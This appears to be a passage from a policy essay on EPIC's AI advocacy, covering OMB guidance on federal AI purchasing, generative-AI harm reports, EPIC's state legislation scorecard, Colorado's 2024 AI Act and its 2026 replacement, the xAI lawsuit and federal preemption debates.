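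OMB's final memorandum, M-24-10 (March 2024), gave EPIC part of what it wanted. For example, OMB presumed emotion recognition to be rights-impacting, so agencies had to apply the extra precautions, but didn't ban it. OMB then asked for advice on purchasing, and six organisations, including EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice, replied in *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget’s Request for Information* (2024). No individuals signed, but the comments name Fergusson as EPIC's contact, so he was probably closely involved.

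The most practical idea from EPIC and the Brennan Center for Justice was to apply an existing purchasing rule to AI. The rule lets federal contracting officers set special standards that a company must meet before it wins a contract, and the Federal Transit Administration already does this for bus manufacturers. Under the proposal, an AI vendor would have to supply its test results, describe its data and explain its system's limits before an agency could sign. This would have given agencies the information when they had the most bargaining power, without waiting for anyone to rewrite the purchasing regulations.

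The groups also wanted agencies to reconsider a purchase if new risks came up during bidding. When the FBI sought a tool for monitoring social media, prospective vendors asked whether they would have to search for activist organisations, a search that could interfere with free speech. Under the groups' proposal, the FBI would have had to review the purchase again after that question, and drop it if it couldn't solve the problem.

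OMB issued guidance on AI purchasing later in 2024. It came after the groups' comments, as EPIC noted, but that doesn't show that the comments influenced it. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced both memoranda. The new one on AI use, M-25-21, has a single category of "high-impact" AI, which still requires impact assessments and testing before use, so some of what EPIC supported survived the change of administration. Federal purchasing terms were still changing in August 2026, when EPIC objected to the General Services Administration's draft.

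OMB guidance can change practice across the federal government without a vote in Congress, but the next administration can replace it just as easily. It also applies to federal agencies, not states, so even the version EPIC wanted wouldn't have directly stopped a state from buying another system like MiDAS.

### The *Generating Harms* reports

EPIC's two reports on generative AI are broader and less closely tied to Fergusson. *Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2023) lists him as one of eight contributors and one of four editors. The sequel, *Generating Harms* (Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues, 2024), lists him as one of four contributors but not as an editor. The credits don't show who wrote which chapter, so we can't safely attribute any particular argument in either report to him.

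Most chapters describe a risk, list the kinds of harm it causes, give examples and propose "interventions". The kinds of harm come from two existing lists. The law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove distinguish physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms, and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini adds others, such as lost opportunities and social stigma. The lists are useful because a single use of AI can cause several harms that need different remedies.

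Days before the January 2024 presidential primary, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told Democrats to save their votes for November. In Fergusson and colleagues' scheme, this harms voters' autonomy, because they are deciding whether to vote based on a lie. It also causes what the 2024 report calls "societal" harm by weakening trust in elections. Neither of the original lists included that category.

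In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on calls with artificial voices cover AI-generated voices. The 2024 report recommends building on that decision. The ruling doesn't apply to online videos, such as the fake one of Biden reinstating the military draft, which had more than 8 million views on Twitter. For those, the report proposes disclosure rules for political advertisements, requirements that AI companies block imitations of known politicians, and a law against deliberate election misinformation. That law would very likely face a free-speech challenge if it covered false claims about candidates as well as false voting instructions.

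Many of the other interventions also need new rules. For instance, Fergusson and colleagues recommended in 2023 that Congress pass a privacy bill and that the FTC write a rule limiting the reuse of personal data to counter scams that imitate a relative's voice. Both would make it harder for scammers to find targets, but neither was in force.

The robocall ruling shows that existing law can work well when an agency wants to use it and the violation is simple. The law already restricted artificial voices, and anyone could listen to a recording of the call. With Fraud Detect, the FTC would first have to find out how a secret system worked, and then divide the blame for the harm between the company and the state.

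## How does EPIC want states to regulate automated decisions, and what was Fergusson's part?

State laws could address both problems in advance by requiring companies to disclose how their systems work and by giving developers and deployers separate duties. EPIC has argued for such laws in several states, but Fergusson's part in that work was small. EPIC credits him as a contributor to its June 2024 guide for judging AI bills. He does not appear to have given testimony, filed a formal comment or published an analysis on a state AI bill under his own name.

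The laws have not done well so far. Colorado passed the first broad one in 2024, then replaced it with a much weaker one in 2026, before the original had taken effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The scorecard

Kara Williams wrote the *AI Legislation Scorecard*, which lists Fergusson as one of five contributors. Williams is also the contact for lawmakers and later gave most of EPIC's state testimony.

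Like Fergusson's 2023 study, the scorecard defines AI by its function, includes simple software, and would require independent audits and ban emotion recognition. These similarities don't show that he wrote those parts. Winters made EPIC's case for a broad definition in *What's in a name?* (2022), a year before the study, and Williams thanks Winters for help with the scorecard.

The scorecard is a checklist with ten headings, from definitions to enforcement, and two of its items count as a "bonus". It has no points or grades, so a lawmaker can use it to see what a bill lacks but not to calculate which of two bills is better.

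EPIC wants state bills to cover AI that affects a consequential decision, even if it isn't the sole or controlling factor. Bills should ban algorithmic discrimination outright and require independent audits at least once a year, with the results sent to regulators automatically. A deployer that finds bias would have to pause the system until it fixed the problem, without interrupting essential services. People would get notice, an explanation, a chance to correct their data, and the right to opt out and have a human decide. Both officials and harmed individuals could sue.

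One item would ban "unexplainable" systems from consequential uses. If interpreted strictly, the ban could exclude many machine-learning models from hiring and lending, and most legislatures probably wouldn't go that far.

The scorecard is mainly about businesses, while nearly all of Fergusson's cases involve government agencies. Williams writes that agencies should meet the same standards "where applicable" and opposes broad exemptions for government use.

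### Colorado's 2024 law

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, on 17 May 2024, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*. The act covered AI that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

Developers also had to give deployers the information they needed to assess a system. Chambers' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* explains that developers had 90 days to tell the attorney general if they learned that a system had discriminated, or reasonably might have. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact and notify people before using it. They also had to explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer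 than 50 employees could be exempt from some of these duties, and certain banks, insurers and health-care businesses had separate exemptions.

Against the scorecard, the act did well on notice and fairly well on definitions. It did badly on discrimination, because EPIC considers a duty of care insufficient, and on testing, because deployers could assess their own systems. Fortune (2024) reported while the bill was pending that companies wouldn't have to submit those assessments routinely. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

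### Why EPIC wants broad definitions

EPIC explained its reasoning most fully in Maryland in February 2025. Its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, and Williams supported S.B. 936 only with amendments offered by its sponsor, Senator Katie Fry Hester. Their testimony, *(Maryland) S.B. 936*, goes through the loopholes in the bill as introduced.

The original bill defined a high-risk system as one "specifically intended to autonomously make" a consequential decision. A developer of tenant-scoring software could therefore avoid the bill's rules by adding a disclaimer that the software wasn't meant to replace human judgement. A landlord using the software could also have an employee approve every recommendation, then argue that the score was no longer the "principal basis" for the decision.

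Fitzgerald and Williams support this with a study of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission an annual bias audit of some hiring tools and publish the results. Researchers found that fewer than 20 of 391 employers had posted the required audit reports or notices. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not have used such tools. But outsiders can't tell which employers used them, which makes the law very hard to enforce.

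EPIC also objected to the duty of care in Maryland's bill. Fitzgerald and Williams argued that civil rights laws forbid discrimination outright, so a "reasonable care" standard would treat discrimination by software more leniently. Their argument is a bit too simple, because under federal employment law an employer can sometimes justify a practice with unequal effects by showing that the job requires it. Their objection to the bill's "rebuttable presumptions" is stronger, because a company that had completed the required paperwork could avoid liability unless the attorney general overcame the presumption in its favour.

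The original bill also let a company refuse an appeal if it thought the appeal wasn't in the person's "best interest". Colorado's 2024 act had a similar exception, as well as a duty of care and a rebuttable presumption. EPIC still defended that act against repeal, evidently preferring a flawed law to no law.

### Independent testing and the right to sue

The Maryland testimony says little about who should test a system. EPIC gave clearer reasons in California, where the state's privacy agency was writing rules on cybersecurity and automated decisions. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Cybersecurity, Risk Assessments, and Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025), which Fergusson didn't sign, warned that internal auditors might rubber-stamp a cybersecurity audit. The groups also objected to letting businesses certify for themselves that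 the benefits of using people's data outweighed the risks, and wanted the agency to be able to overrule the businesses.

Companies also have a reason not to look hard for bias in their own software, because finding discrimination creates evidence against them. In January 2026, Williams testified for a New York bill that would require regular independent audits (EPIC, 2026). The scorecard says that auditors should be independent and qualified but doesn't specify who chooses and pays them, which matters because an auditor who depends on the developer for repeat business may not be very independent.

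EPIC's other main request is a private right of action. According to EPIC (2025), Williams argued for one in January 2025 before a group of more than 200 state lawmakers who meet to discuss AI policy. Williams did so again that March for Maryland's H.B. 1331.

Colorado's budget is a good argument for it. The replacement law gives the attorney general exclusive power to enforce its requirements, but the legislature assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee and provided only $46,190 for the first year, which isn't enough to investigate many companies.

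Companies worry about lawsuits and about exposing trade secrets. The first worry is reasonable because the scorecard calls for statutory damages, which a person can claim without proving a financial loss. If a law set damages at $1,000 and an employer forgot to notify 10,000 applicants, it could owe $10 million even if it had judged every application fairly. Letting people sue only when a violation had harmed them would avoid this, though it would give companies less reason to send the notices. EPIC is willing to compromise on this point and welcomed the "limited" private right of action in S.B. 936, which it described as letting harmed consumers "vindicate their rights in court".

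### The case against these laws

The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025) lists the tech industry group Chamber of Progress and the Maryland Retailers Alliance among the opponents of Maryland's H.B. 1331. Critics of such laws make three main arguments, and EPIC has answered some better than others.

The first is that discrimination is already illegal, whether a manager or a program does it. On this view, new laws impose paperwork on companies that treat people fairly and do little more to help victims. Williams concedes in the scorecard that many existing laws offer "meaningful recourse for AI harms". EPIC replies that someone who doesn't know that software rejected them, or what data it used, can hardly prove discrimination. That is a strong argument for notices and explanations, but a weaker one for risk-management programmes, which applicants never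 see.

The second is cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado hadn't published any quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost businesses. EPIC has offered two replies. One came from Williams, who said a Washington state bill would cover "only a small fraction of AI use cases", those where AI was a substantial factor in an important decision (Inside AI Policy, *Washington state lawmakers to consider controversial automated decision-making bill*, 2026). But the scorecard's definition is much wider and includes any use that could meaningfully affect someone's emotional or reputational well-being, so this reply wouldn't work for a bill that followed that definition closely.

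In California, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America replied that the proposed rules wouldn't be an unreasonable burden because Colorado's act would soon require many of the same things. This argument was fair in February 2025, but Colorado has since dropped its requirement for impact assessments.

The third argument is that companies would face a patchwork of state rules. "Having 50 different standards makes it very difficult," Matt Lenz of BSA, a software industry group, said in Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023). EPIC's answer was that other states were already introducing bills based on Colorado's, so a company could meet similar requirements with one process. This works only if the states' rules stay similar. California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that the two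 states have "vastly different thresholds" for what they cover. EPIC would accept some of this variation, since it doesn't want state or federal laws to override more protective local ones.

### How Colorado changed its mind

Polis had reservations about the 2024 act when he signed it. In August 2025 he called a special session, partly to revise it, and legislators considered two main bills. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the original act, proposed an "AI Sunshine Act" that would have kept only people's rights to notice, to an explanation, and to see and correct their personal data. A House bill would have replaced the act with a statement that existing discrimination law applied to AI. EPIC (2025) reported that Williams testified for the first bill and Calli Schroeder against the second. The legislature adopted neither proposal and instead delayed the act from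 February to 30 June 2026.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued to block Colorado's act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six constitutional claims, including that the act forced developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. On 24 April the US Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination. The department's theory is that a company afraid of liability for unequal results would treat people differently by race or sex to even out those results. The scorecard also covers unequal effects and exempts efforts to increase diversity, so a ruling for the department would threaten EPIC's model as well.

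No court has made such a ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reported that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) counts this as the first legal victory for the department's AI task force. It was a practical success, but the judge didn't decide whether the act was constitutional.

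The replacement, SB 26-189, had unusually broad support. At a Senate committee hearing on 5 May, the state's ACLU, a disability coalition and the Colorado Technology Association backed it. Consumer Reports and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted changes, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The summary doesn't list EPIC among the speakers. Polis signed the bill on 14 May. Rodriguez told CBS News that the 2024 law "was pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time.

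### What takes effect in January

As of early December 2026, Colorado's protections are not in force. The 2024 act never took effect, and only a few parts of the replacement, mainly on rule-making and funding, started when Polis signed it. The rest applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* differs from the earlier act in these ways:

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
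|---|---|---|
| AI it covers | A "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | AI that "materially" influences one |
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | Relies on existing law |
| Testing | Deployers assess their own systems | No assessment required |
| Human review of adverse decisions | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

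In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC regretted the loss of "important safety and testing requirements". But the new law is fairly close to the Sunshine Act that EPIC had supported nine months earlier, and in one respect it is better. After an adverse decision, a person can ask for review by someone with the training and authority to overturn it, who must consider the available primary evidence and may not "default to the system output". This addresses EPIC's worry about rubber-stamping well, provided companies don't often find such reviews commercially unreasonable.

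The law also voids most contract clauses that would shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to another company. This provision resembles Fergusson's proposal to write protective contract terms into law.

The exemptions are a bigger problem. The law largely exempts many insurers and health-care organisations, as well as activities "relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", which could exclude products like Fraud Detect. A court might still find that the law covers a decision to suspend someone's payments, because it applies to public benefits and eligibility. But the law defines a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado", and it isn't obvious that a state benefits agency is one.

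Until 2030, companies will also usually have 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. The attorney general doesn't have to give that time to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Weiser must adopt rules by 1 January. After his department published a revised draft on 6 October, Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date they must be followed. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. Williams testified at the hearing on 26 October.

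Even then, penalties may be delayed. The April order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also covers the replacement law. It gives xAI 28 days after the final rules to request an injunction, and bars penalties for alleged violations up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If Weiser adopted the rules on 31 December, xAI could file as late as 28 January, so the law's first weeks would pass without any risk of penalties under the order. The court could change the order, and the suit may be partly moot because the legislature removed many of the provisions that xAI challenged.

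### Could federal law override the states?

Federal preemption, which displaces state law, would make much of this irrelevant. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senators proposed a five-year compromise, then voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the provision, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

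The compromise would have exempted state laws that didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC replied that a law aimed at harm from AI necessarily burdens AI more than other things. It gave the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists' voices from imitation. Fitzgerald argued that the repeated rewrites showed members of Congress knew a sweeping ban "simply does not work". The objection about burden is stronger, because a court could have read the exemption so narrowly that it protected almost nothing.

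The Trump administration then tried other approaches. An executive order in December 2025 created the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, and in March 2026 the White House published a national legislative framework, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue but can't repeal a state statute. In June 2026, Jung was still discussing the compromises a federal preemption law would need, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still expected the Colorado and California rules to take effect on schedule.
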